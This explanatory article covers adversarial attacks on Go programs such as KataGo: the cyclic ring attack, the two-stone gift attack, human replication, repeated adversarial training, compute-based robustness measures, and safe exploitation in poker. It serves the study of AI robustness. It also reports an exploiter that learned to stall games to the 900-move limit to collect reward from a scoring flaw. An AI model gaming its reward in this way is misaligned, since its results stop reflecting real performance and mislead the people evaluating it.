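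## If people can use the trick, are the programs superhuman?

Kellin Pelrine, who annotated the exploiter's games, learned the cyclic attack by studying the game records and then beat several programs without computer help during play. The February 2023 LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about 6 dan amateur in his active years, roughly the level of an international master in chess.

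Wang and colleagues and the project's page *Human games* give these results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | even games | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | bot receives 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | won in all cases |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | won 6 of 9 |
| KataGo, newer 18-block network | 100,000 visits per move | won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | won |

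JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, with a rank of 9 dan, and its operators had no connection to the team. Fifteen games were enough to establish Pelrine as the favourite, since his true win rate was at least 68 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The nine games against Leela Zero are less conclusive, because his true win rate there could be anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent. For the settings with 100,000 visits, there is proof that the attack can succeed but no win rate.

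In the nine-stone game, the bot had Pelrine's inner group surrounded almost from the start. By move 141 he had closed a ring around the bot's ring, but his stones had so many weak points that the bot could easily have captured some of them or made its own group live. It did neither, and resigned after move 227.

### What the press reported

The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2023, and other outlets repeated it. In *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*, PC Gamer noted that Pelrine had "a bit of help" because a program had found the plan for him. It joked that people might still have a chance if they followed a machine's orders closely enough. The first poster in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) complained that the newspaper article didn't make clear which program had lost.

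Other players soon repeated the attack. Wang and colleagues list independent wins by humans who used it against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai (another open-source program) and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. In the LessWrong discussion, the team mentions a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who seems to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them a nine-stone handicap.

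### A narrow player with a portable idea

The exploiter plays at a novice's level, but the attack it found is a plan that a person can describe in a few sentences. A good player can add that plan to everything else they know about the game.

Pelrine's games show that using the attack also takes broader knowledge of Go. An attacker must hold enough of the board elsewhere for capturing the ring to decide the game. In the one game he lost to JBXKata005, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot still had enough points to win. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. Against Leela Zero at the same setting, he passed up a safe connecting move for a riskier one that started the encirclement. That choice makes sense only if the player expects the opponent to miss the danger, but Pelrine could make it once and play soundly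 for the rest of the game.

General skill also seems to help the attack work on new opponents. The exploiter won only 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won two thirds of his. The comparison isn't exact, because the exploiter faced a version with up to 40,000 visits per move and Pelrine played his nine games against a version with 4,096, though he also won at 100,000. The exploiter probably did worse because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies, while Pelrine could see what Leela Zero was doing and adjust.

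An attacker can therefore develop a plan against a program that anyone can download, then use it against one that nobody outside the company can inspect. Pelrine didn't need the victims' weights or their networks' outputs. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that he later did the same with the "gift attack", a trick from a different exploiter, which rescues groups that should have died.

Nobody has measured how much ordinary skill the attack requires. According to the LessWrong post, its readers probably can't beat the programs themselves, and its instructions are intended only for people with good basic Go skills. Researchers could measure the skill required by teaching players of different ranks the same plan and testing them against the programs.

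### Who gets the credit for the win?

Go programs had been considered superhuman since 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. After Pelrine's wins, Gary Marcus wrote in *David beats Go-liath* (2023) that "superhuman" intelligence isn't always what people think it is, even in a limited domain. The LessWrong post made the stronger claim in its title. Readers disliked an earlier version of the title that said Go had been "unsolved", because a game is solved only when perfect play is known, and Go has never been solved in that sense.

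One commenter objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a costly KataGo-style training run had found. The post's author replied with an example from chess. A player preparing for Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use any refutation it found of one of his favourite openings. If the player won that way, they would still have beaten Carlsen. The author argued that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the score doesn't depend on where they learned them.

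The commenter thought the comparison failed because of the scale of the search. If someone queried a simulator of Carlsen millions of times to train an exploiter, it would be doubtful whether that person had beaten him. The author answered that nobody can memorise millions of positions, so whatever the computer finds has to be compressed into an idea that the player can apply to new positions, and that chess players learn such ideas from human coaches too. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could use as the exploiter uses KataGo's.

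Pelrine's games support the author's first point, since he applied the plan to different programs and from very different starting positions. The claim about Carlsen can't be tested for now, because nobody can play a grandmaster a million times while keeping him from learning. Carlsen would also stop playing an opening that kept losing. KataGo's weights stay the same from game to game, so it can lose to the same trick fifteen times in a row. This counts against its strength only if strength includes learning from defeat. It surely does in a match between a person and a program, because the person is allowed to learn.

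Lee Sedol's single win against AlphaGo also involved a trick, by his own account, but people have always counted it as a win. According to 경향신문's *[여적]신공지능*, a column in a South Korean newspaper, Lee said on television in April 2026 that his famous winning move was a trick he tried because he could hardly win by normal means.

### One program's bug?

The same commenter also suggested that the problem might be specific to KataGo, since the exploiter did so badly against other programs. Tony Wang replied for the team with an argument based on ratings.

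He argued that even if ELF OpenGo were only as good as the best human, the exploiter would rank in the world's top 250 by winning 3.5 per cent of games against it. Since the exploiter loses to a weak amateur like himself, those wins can't come from ordinary skill, so ELF must have the flaw too. Wang added that the exploiter won those games by capturing rings.

The commenter withdrew the objection. David Wu then reported setting up ring positions by hand for Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero. He found that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. The team also pointed to a video in which FineArt and Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, misjudge such positions. This is weaker evidence for Golaxy, because a program can misjudge a position that an attacker would never manage to set up against it.

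### Two meanings of "superhuman"

Wang and colleagues went on calling the programs superhuman, and so did the team's July 2023 post, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. They distinguish a program's average-case performance from its worst-case performance. A rating measures how a program does against opponents playing more or less as people usually play. To describe the worst case, let H be all the strategies that a person could carry out without help, and let p(s) be the program's chance of beating strategy s. Its worst result against people is then

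$$W = \min_{s \in H}\, p(s)$$

This is an easier standard to meet than exploitability, which allows any opponent, including one no human could imitate. If W is above one half, no human can expect to beat the program, however well they prepare. Pelrine's results put W for JBXKata005 at about 0.07 or lower. Even on the most cautious reading of his fifteen games, it is no more than 0.32.

W depends on the program, not on what people know, so it must have been just as low before anyone had heard of the cyclic attack, when JBXKata005 was beating nearly everyone it played. Games against professionals couldn't reveal this, because the professionals weren't using the strategy that would have beaten the program. A long record of wins is therefore weak evidence about W if all the opponents play alike.

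The two measures are also less independent than they look, because a program's average result depends on who plays against it. If every strong player on KGS learned the attack, a vulnerable bot's rank would fall even if the bot itself didn't change.

Wang and colleagues had expected average and worst-case strength to be more closely linked in Go than in most fields, because every game is against an opponent trying to win. Tseng and colleagues call Go a favourable domain for robustness for the same reason. The LessWrong title is right about the tested programs if "superhuman" means that no human can beat them, but wrong if it means that they play ordinary Go better than any human. A match in 2026 gave fresh evidence that they do.

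### Shin Jin-seo takes two stones

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since Lee's match with AlphaGo. He took a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He told Son of the Korea JoongAng Daily that he chose two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", while three would have made him the favourite. But the Korea Times reports that some analysts thought he might need as many as six, and according to 경향신문, few professionals held out against KataGo in practice games with three.

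The conditions were generous to the human in other ways. 羅 (2026) reports in *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」* that KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours for each game.

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. He said afterwards that KataGo's unusual second move in the first game had made a month of preparation useless, although he thought the move lost KataGo about a point. He resigned that game after 245 moves. He won the next two, the last by 11.5 points after building up territory and avoiding large fights.

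These wins came from ordinary Go. Shin had spent months studying KataGo and was a far stronger player than Pelrine, yet he needed a head start of two stones, while Pelrine had won after giving a KataGo bot nine. The versions and settings were different, and KataGo had been training on ring positions since late 2022, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that Pelrine's advantage came from one specific discovery and that general preparation helps much less. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones.

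He also noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A human would try a complicated move and hope for a mistake. According to NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」*, KataGo avoids such moves because it estimates that they have a lower chance of winning. That fits how its search works, since it evaluates moves against good replies, and a move that relies on a mistake scores poorly against those.

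### Ke Jie's advice to play badly

In August 2026, another champion, Ke Jie, seemed to contradict Shin. Ke, who lost all three games against AlphaGo in 2017, said during a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an item that a media account uploaded to a Chinese news site, quotes him as saying that researchers first set a very weak program against strong ones, and people then found that they could do the same. He said they play chaotic moves, the program follows passively, and they can win even after giving it nine stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this in 2017.

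This is a remark, and the item describes no games that would test it. Ke was probably talking about the cyclic attack, since his account closely resembles its history, but "chaos" poorly describes how the attack works. Wang and colleagues tried several simple programs against KataGo, including one that played random moves, and none did well once KataGo had at least four visits per move. The moves in the cyclic attack may look senseless to a professional, but they build a particular shape. AlphaGo may well have shared the weakness, since several later programs built on similar principles do, but nobody has published a test of the attack on the version that beat Ke.

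Ke and Shin don't really disagree. Shin was talking about even games of normal Go, and Ke said the trick wins by exploiting a bug, not through real strength.

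## Does training on the attack protect the victim?

KataGo's weights stay the same from game to game, but its developers keep training new versions. In mid-December 2022, they began training it on the cyclic attack. From then on, 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides from there and learned from these games as it did from the rest.

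The developers kept the share small to avoid weakening KataGo's ordinary play. If David Wu is right that fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand has a large ring in real danger, the extra games could still have given KataGo at least 80 per cent more practice with such rings. According to Tseng and colleagues, the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found new kinds of ring positions for KataGo to practise on.

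Training on the attack worked against the original cyclic exploiter, which had won every game against the older KataGo playing without search. The exploiter won only 119 of 2,050 games (about 6 per cent) against a 60-block network from May 2023, also playing without search, and none of 50 games when that network had 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further, which restored its win rate to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits. This took 1,154.9 GPU-days, about half the compute of its original training. Even with 100,000 visits, the May 2023 network lost 17.5 per cent of 40 games. The exploiter still won by capturing rings, but built them slightly differently.

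The May 2023 network had trained on rings for only five months. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much ring training, judging by the amount of training data. They estimate that, with just 64 visits per move, both networks are stronger than any human.

### A gift of two stones

For one attack on the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues started from an early checkpoint of the original exploiter, saved before it had settled on building rings. They hoped it would explore other strategies. After about 1,700 GPU-days of further training, the new exploiter won 91 per cent of games against KataGo with 512 visits. Including its earlier training, it used 6 per cent as much computing as its victim.

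This exploiter gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, using a shape Go players call "sending two, receiving one". The shape starts with three points in a row, with a KataGo stone in the middle and an empty point on either side. KataGo fills the right-hand point, making a group of two stones whose only liberty is the left-hand point. The exploiter plays there and captures both stones. Its capturing stone now has one liberty, the middle point, so KataGo's natural reply would be to play there and recapture.

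But that would restore the position from before the gift. Most rule sets forbid repeating an earlier position, a rule called superko, so KataGo has to play elsewhere first, which gives the exploiter time to secure an eye. Even without superko, the gift would be pointless, because the captures would only lead back to the starting position. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves they forbid.

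*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, follows one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 per cent. It first offers two stones at move 206, harmlessly, and keeps doing so afterwards. At move 263, the exploiter makes one eye for a group that should die. KataGo's offer at move 344 lets the group make a second eye and live. The same thing happens on the left side of the board at move 366, and the exploiter wins by 10.5 points.

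During training, this exploiter also learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, and at one point 59 per cent of its games ended this way. The training code scored these games from the board as it stood, so the exploiter could be rewarded for a position it would have lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues then penalised reaching the limit more heavily than any ordinary loss, and the exploiter stopped stalling.

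The finished exploiter won no games against the original 40-block KataGo network or the vision transformer, even when they had only 4 visits per move. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions too, so he thinks it more likely that the exploiter had specialised in steering the December 2023 network into them than that only recent networks have the weakness.

The gift attack also fails against deeper search, with the exploiter's win rate dropping sharply once KataGo has more than about 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine made the attack work against KataGo without search but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. He and his colleagues suggest that the attack requires KataGo to value the gift above moves elsewhere without searching far enough to see what follows. More search makes it harder to meet both conditions at once.

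### The ring returns

Tseng and colleagues also continued training the exploiter that had beaten the May 2023 network. After another 1,098 GPU-days of training against newer versions of KataGo, the exploiter won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 27 per cent with 65,536. It almost always built the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original exploiter had varied its shapes more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had blocked some versions of the attack and pushed the exploiter towards a narrower one.

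In February 2024, Wu added positions from this exploiter and the gift exploiter to KataGo's training. The gift exploiter had been winning 91 per cent of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, but by May 2024 it won none of 200. The ring exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. KataGo adapted faster than it had to the original exploiter, which took several hundred million training steps.

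But a third exploiter, also developed from the one that beat the May 2023 network, needed only 293 more GPU-days of training to beat the May 2024 network. It built larger, oblong rings and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training because games against KataGo with that much search took so much compute.

The third exploiter also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The earlier exploiter, trained specifically against that network, won only 27 per cent despite almost four times as much additional training. It had probably settled on a version of the attack that was hard to improve, so the amount of training it received overstates how hard the December network was to beat.

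Pelrine's attempts to copy the two attacks support this. He failed more than 20 times with the earlier exploiter's attack before beating the December network at 512 visits. In the winning game, his last move threatening the ring also threatened to capture other stones, which may have kept KataGo from responding to the larger danger. With the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

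### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to keep the program useful for ordinary play and relied on positions that people had collected. Tseng and colleagues built a stronger defence by training the victim and the exploiter in turn for nine rounds, starting from the original 40-block KataGo network and the original cyclic exploiter. The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself.

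In each round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the current exploiter with 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100 per cent. It was still easy to beat with very little search.

Across all nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the exploiters took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known exploiter therefore takes far less compute than finding the next attack to train against.

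Every exploiter still attacked a ring, but the group inside the ring varied. One exploiter made it very large. In later rounds it was small or contained kos, and the last exploiter made it almost as small as possible. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, who can usually save the ring by capturing the inner group in time.

The fifth, sixth and eighth exploiters did poorly against their own victims once those victims searched. This was probably because the exploiters had got stuck while learning, not because the defence was working, since the ninth exploiter beat the same victims. Against the final victim, the ninth exploiter won 59 per cent of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when it used 65,536, although the exploiter had never trained against more than 512.

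### Fresh attacks on the final victim

The ninth exploiter had trained alongside the victims. To test whether an attacker could succeed without doing so, Tseng and colleagues took the early checkpoint they had used for the gift attack and trained it only against the final victim. Including its earlier training, this exploiter used 1,401 GPU-days, about 5 per cent of the computing used to train the victim. It won 81 per cent of games when the victim had 512 visits, as mentioned earlier, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

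The exploiter won with another kind of ring, held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap of one line between them. The pairs normally stay connected, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the defender can play on the other. The exploiter surrounds the ring and threatens one of these joints while leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. The victim should capture some of them, but it connects the joint instead, which fills one of the ring's last liberties and lets the exploiter capture the whole ring.

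Another exploiter started from the finished cyclic exploiter and trained for 211 more GPU-days. It won 91 per cent of games against the final victim at 512 visits but 5 per cent at 4,096. It passes on its first few turns. When it does this as Black, the victim could pass too and win on the komi bonus given to White, but a KataGo setting prevented that. Its wins as Black therefore depended on the setting, though Tseng and colleagues think it would otherwise have found a different cyclic attack.

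The nine rounds made the victim harder to beat when it searches deeply. Neither new exploiter overcame this, and their progress had slowed by the end of training. It is hard to know whether more training would have helped, because the original exploiter's breakthrough came suddenly. The ninth exploiter's results show that the final victim still has weaknesses at high visit counts, even if these two attacks don't exploit them.

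### Did the victims learn about rings or about particular attacks?

Training against a fixed exploiter rewards the victim for anything that beats that exploiter. The victim could learn that a ring needs eyes or liberties like any other group, which would protect it against many versions of the attack. It could instead learn to recognise only the ring shapes that this exploiter builds, and stay vulnerable to others.

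The results look more like the second. The May 2024 network almost always beat the exploiter whose positions it had trained on, but lost most of its games to one that built a larger ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the victims learn doesn't carry over smoothly from one version of the attack to another. They also note that an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time, so the networks fail even the modest standard of not making game-losing blunders that an amateur would avoid.

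The nine rounds did, however, give the final victim some protection against an exploiter it had never met. The exploiter trained against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5 per cent of games against this victim. The ninth exploiter, which had never trained against the December network, beat that network in 66 per cent of games at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096. The final victim may have done better because practice against nine exploiters in turn covered more kinds of ring than KataGo's collected positions did, but the networks and training methods also differed in other ways.

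The new exploiters kept building rings partly because most of them developed from exploiters that already did. The two that started from the early checkpoint are a better test. One found the gift attack and the other returned to rings. Together with the transformer's losses to rings, this suggests that rings are an unusually common weakness, but two runs are too few to show how many other weaknesses exist.

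### Could attacks become too expensive?

Wang and colleagues thought much more training of this kind could plausibly make exploiting KataGo take more computing than anyone could obtain. Their retrained exploiter had needed more computing than the original for each gain in win rate. *Beyond the Board*, the team's later summary, also reports that finding the new attacks took more training than attacking an undefended KataGo.

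To measure this, Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness as the least computing needed to train a successful exploiter. If c(π′) is the computing used to train a player π′, then the robustness of a program π is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi'}\{\,c(\pi') : \pi' \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

where π′ may use no more computing per move than π. An experiment can only give an upper limit, because someone may find a cheaper attack. For p = 0.5, the robustness also can't exceed the cost of training π itself, since repeating that training should produce a player that wins half the games. The best possible defence would therefore make finding a trick as expensive as training an equally strong Go program.

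The ring exploiters cost much less than that. The table counts all the training behind each exploiter, including that of the exploiters it developed from:

| Victim | Exploiter's GPU-days | Share of victim's GPU-days | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 40-block network | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
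| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | 7,337 | 26% | 59% | 42% |

The first share is lower than the 14 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The last share is also somewhat low because the victim's total includes the compute used to train the exploiters it practised against. Without that compute, the share would be about a third.

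At 4,096 visits, every defended victim lost less often than the original network, even though the exploiter it faced had more training. But among the KataGo networks, more training on rings did not steadily increase the computing needed for an attack. The May 2024 network had trained on rings the most, yet its exploiter had the highest win rate of the three and used the least computing relative to its victim's training. An attacker who already had the May 2023 exploiter could have trained the May 2024 one with less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the May 2024 network.

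These experiments don't rule out Wang and colleagues' suggestion. KataGo trained on special positions in well under 1 per cent of its games, and the nine rounds added only 282 GPU-days to a victim already trained for over 21,000. A victim trained against hundreds of different exploiters might learn a general way to evaluate rings. So far, though, there is no sign that the computation needed for an attack is rising towards an infeasible level.

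More defensive training could also weaken a program in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original 40-block network won 66 per cent of games against the final victim of the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues estimated the difference at about 107 Elo points, so the defended program is still far stronger than any human.

The researchers think the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find attacks, so more efficient ways of training attackers would let victims practise against many more of them. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, or updating the victim while an attacker is learning to beat it, since these attacks rely on the victim staying fixed.

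### KataGo since 2024

The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and Pelrine won with the larger ring that July. Even then, the network wasn't KataGo's strongest. A larger, 28-block series had begun to appear in May, but the researchers didn't attack it because they would first have had to adapt their code.

KataGo has trained much more since then. The latest main-run network listed on its training website had trained on about 5.94 billion samples, compared with 4.32 billion for the May 2024 network. If ring positions kept the same share of the training, it had trained on them more than twice as much. The website's updates, which run to April 2026, describe stronger networks and new software but don't mention the cyclic attack or any test against it.

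The weakness may extend beyond rings. An April 2025 entry on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that a small 6-block network may play unusually badly when very large groups or capturing races are involved, and that Go networks in general are already weak in such situations. The entry is a general caution and does not report a test of the main networks against an exploiter.

In 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, claims in *Transformers are here* that they misread complicated fights less often. That could help with rings, but the earlier vision transformer lost most of its games once an exploiter had trained against it. Testing the new networks only against old exploiters would reveal little, because the May 2024 network passed that test and then lost to a new exploiter after 293 GPU-days of further training.

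## Must exploiting one opponent cost strength against others?

Poker researchers studied this question years before anyone attacked KataGo. A poker program that plays an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, but it often wins little from a weak opponent, so researchers wanted programs that adapt to the opponent. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured how much strength such a program loses when it then meets a different opponent.

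### Best responses at the poker table

The game was a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. Players bet between stages, and either may fold, giving up the hand. If nobody folds, the player with the better cards wins the pot. Results are in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the standard bet in the early rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

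The full game is too large for anyone to compute a best response, so the researchers grouped similar hands to make a smaller version. They typically watched the target program play five million hands and counted how often it took each action in each situation. Then they computed the best response to those frequencies within the smaller game. If they had never seen the target in a situation, they assumed it would call, meaning match the other player's bet.

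They did this for seven programs. Each response then played all seven, plus a near-equilibrium program called CFR5:

| Response trained on | Result against its target | Worst result against another program | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | −129 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | −14 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | −148 |
| S1239 | 106 | −89 | 3 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | −11 |
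| S2298 | 33 | −50 | 2 |

The response to A60 won almost three times as much from A60 as A60 would have lost by folding every hand, but it lost to all the other programs. A60 is a poor player, a failed early attempt at an exploitive program, and CFR5 beats it by 93 millibets. Yet all six responses trained on other programs lost to A60. CFR5 beat all seven programs, by 17 to 123 millibets, with an average of 56.

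Even a small change of opponent reduced winnings. The same method produced S1239 and S1399, which differ only in how long the computation ran. Against S1239, the response trained on S1239 won 106 millibets, while the response trained on S1399 won 75.

Some of this brittleness probably didn't help the responses beat their targets. A best response can play any way in situations its target never reaches. These responses played as if an opponent in those situations would always call, which would hurt them against one who got there and did something else.

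### What a gain costs

In rock-paper-scissors it is possible to work out exactly how much risk a player must take to exploit an opponent. Take again the opponent who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Three ways of playing against this opponent give these averages per round:

| Strategy | Gain against this opponent | Most it can lose to anyone |
|---|---|---|
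| Each throw one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

In the middle row, the rock throws break even against this opponent and the paper throws, which make up two thirds of the total, gain 0.25 each, so the average gain is two thirds of 0.25. This strategy loses an average of one third per throw to an opponent who always throws paper, because paper beats the rock throws and ties the rest. It loses the same amount to an opponent who always throws scissors, because it wins the third of its throws that are rock and loses the two thirds that are paper.

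The first 0.167 of gain therefore requires 0.333 of risk, or half a point gained for each point risked. The last 0.083 requires another 0.667 of risk, or an eighth of a point gained for each point risked, which is four times as much risk for the same gain.

Johanson and colleagues turned this into a method called the restricted Nash response. Imagine an opponent who plays a known, fixed strategy with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the player most. The player can't tell which is happening. The restricted Nash response is the player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game. If g(x) is what strategy x gains on average against the fixed strategy, and ℓ(x) is the most it can lose on average to anyone, then in a game with value zero it maximises

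$$p\,g(x) - (1-p)\,\ell(x)$$

When p is 0, this gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1, it gives a best response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, moving from the equal mix towards the middle row adds half a point of gain for each point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if p/2 is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 2/3. Moving on to pure paper adds only an eighth of a point for each further point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if p/8 is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 8/9. A player who is 85 per cent sure of the opponent's habits, and fears the worst otherwise, should therefore play the middle row, which still throws rock a third of the time.

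The formula also shows that no other strategy can gain more from the fixed opponent without risking more. Such a strategy would score higher than the restricted Nash response, which already has the highest score. McCracken and Bowling had earlier proposed limiting risk and finding the strategy that gains the most within that limit, but this took too much computing for anything beyond rock-paper-scissors. A restricted Nash response for poker took less than a day to compute on one processor.

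The researchers computed one for each of the seven poker programs, choosing p so that the response could lose about 100 millibets per hand at most in the smaller game:

| Restricted response trained on | Result against its target | Worst result against another program | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 85 | −23 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 234 | −28 | 57 |
| A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| A80 | 293 | −29 | 46 |
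| S1239 | 111 | −20 | 59 |
| S1399 | 112 | −24 | 58 |
| S2298 | 31 | −11 | 54 |

Against S1239, the restricted response won slightly more than the supposed best response. This is possible because the researchers computed both in the smaller game from an estimated model, so neither is exactly right for real poker. The restricted response's worst result against another program was −20, compared with −89 for the best response. Nearly all of the best response's weakness against other programs was therefore unnecessary for exploiting S1239.

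Exploiting A60 did weaken play against other programs. The unrestricted response won 2,170 millibets against A60 but averaged −472 against the seven others. Limiting the risk raised that average to about 7 but cut the win against A60 to 582. CFR5 averaged about 51 against the same seven programs.

These calculations give the worst-case loss, which a player's actual opponents may not inflict. Davis (2015) likewise finds that a poker program's exploitability can be a poor guide to its results against a variety of opponents. In the first poker table, though, the best responses lost heavily to programs that weren't trying to exploit them.

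A player that can switch strategies doesn't need a single strategy that works against everybody. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four responses and a learning rule that chose among them during matches of 1,000 hands. With best responses, the program did better on average than CFR5 against the four opponents it had prepared for, but the whole advantage came from one very weak opponent. It did poorly against two competition programs it had never played. With restricted responses, it won more than CFR5 did against both groups.

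### Exploitation without risk

In rock-paper-scissors, any gain from exploiting an opponent carries some risk. Tuomas Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried, who worked on poker programs, conjectured that this is true in general. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that they later disproved their conjecture.

Exploitation can be safe when the opponent plays a "gift", a strategy that isn't a best response to at least one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player can then collect more than the value of the game while still playing an equilibrium strategy, and may later risk the surplus.

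Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy averages zero against the equal mix. Suppose the rules add a fourth option, forfeiting the round, which always loses a point. If the opponent forfeits once, the player gains a point and can throw paper in the next round instead of mixing equally, in the hope that the opponent favours rock. Even if the opponent throws scissors, the player's expected total is no worse than zero.

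One of their algorithms keeps a running count k of these gifts, starting at zero. After round t it updates the count by

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t, \tau_t) - v$$

where v is the value of the game, x<sub>t</sub> is the strategy the player used, and u is the average payoff. τ<sub>t</sub> is the most cautious interpretation of what the opponent did: it fits the actions the player saw and assumes perfect play everywhere else. The player switches to a best response only when its exploitability is no greater than k. Lucky wins don't count, because u averages over the player's own random choices and the cards. This version also needs to see the opponent's private cards after each hand.

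Real poker programs probably give many gifts, since CFR5 beat all seven opponents without trying to adapt to them. CFR5 only approximates an equilibrium, so its winnings don't measure those gifts exactly.

Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for the larger forms of poker, so later work starts from a strategy that is already somewhat exploitable. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst result this starting strategy could get. The player may then risk whatever it has gained above that level. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires that the player not become more exploitable by exploiting an opponent. It also covers deceptive opponents, who might fake a weakness to lure the player into a trap.

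*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) instead gives the player a fixed allowance ρ. If W(x) is the worst average result of strategy x, and v<sub>ref</sub> is what the starting strategy guarantees, the player may use only strategies for which

$$W(x) \geq v_{\text{ref}} - \rho$$

The limit also applies to strategies the player uses solely to learn about the opponent. Unlike an account of gifts, this allowance doesn't run out, so a player could lose an average of ρ more in every round. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an algorithm with a looser guarantee. The algorithm keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one, and the player receives at least the guaranteed payoff with high probability instead of always.

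All these methods protect a player that may be wrong about its opponent. The Go exploiter didn't need such protection during training, because a frozen KataGo can't change how it plays or deliberately mislead its opponent.

### Go doesn't require mixing

In rock-paper-scissors, a player loses to anyone who can predict their next throw. In poker, a player who bets only with good cards reveals how good their hand is. In Go, players take turns and see the whole board, so a good move stays good even if the opponent expects it.

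Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that when a game has hidden information, as poker does, the best strategy in one part can depend on what the players would do in parts they never reach. Without hidden information, each part can be solved separately. Go has no hidden information, so the best moves in a position depend only on that position and any earlier boards that the superko rule forbids repeating.

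In principle, someone could work backwards from finished games to find which positions are won and which are lost. With a komi of 7.5 points, every finished game is a win or a loss. An earlier position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if no move does. Nobody can do this in practice, but the argument shows what a perfect player could do.

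In a won position, a perfect player makes a move that keeps the win, and it can make the same move every time even if the opponent knows it in advance. In a lost position, every move loses against perfect replies, so the player can choose the one most likely to make this particular opponent go wrong. It can therefore try to build a ring against KataGo without worsening its worst-case result.

A player that always won from winning positions, and from losing positions played the moves most likely to make KataGo err, would be unexploitable and also a best response to KataGo. It would not face the trade-off in rock-paper-scissors, where exploiting an opponent means risking being exploited.

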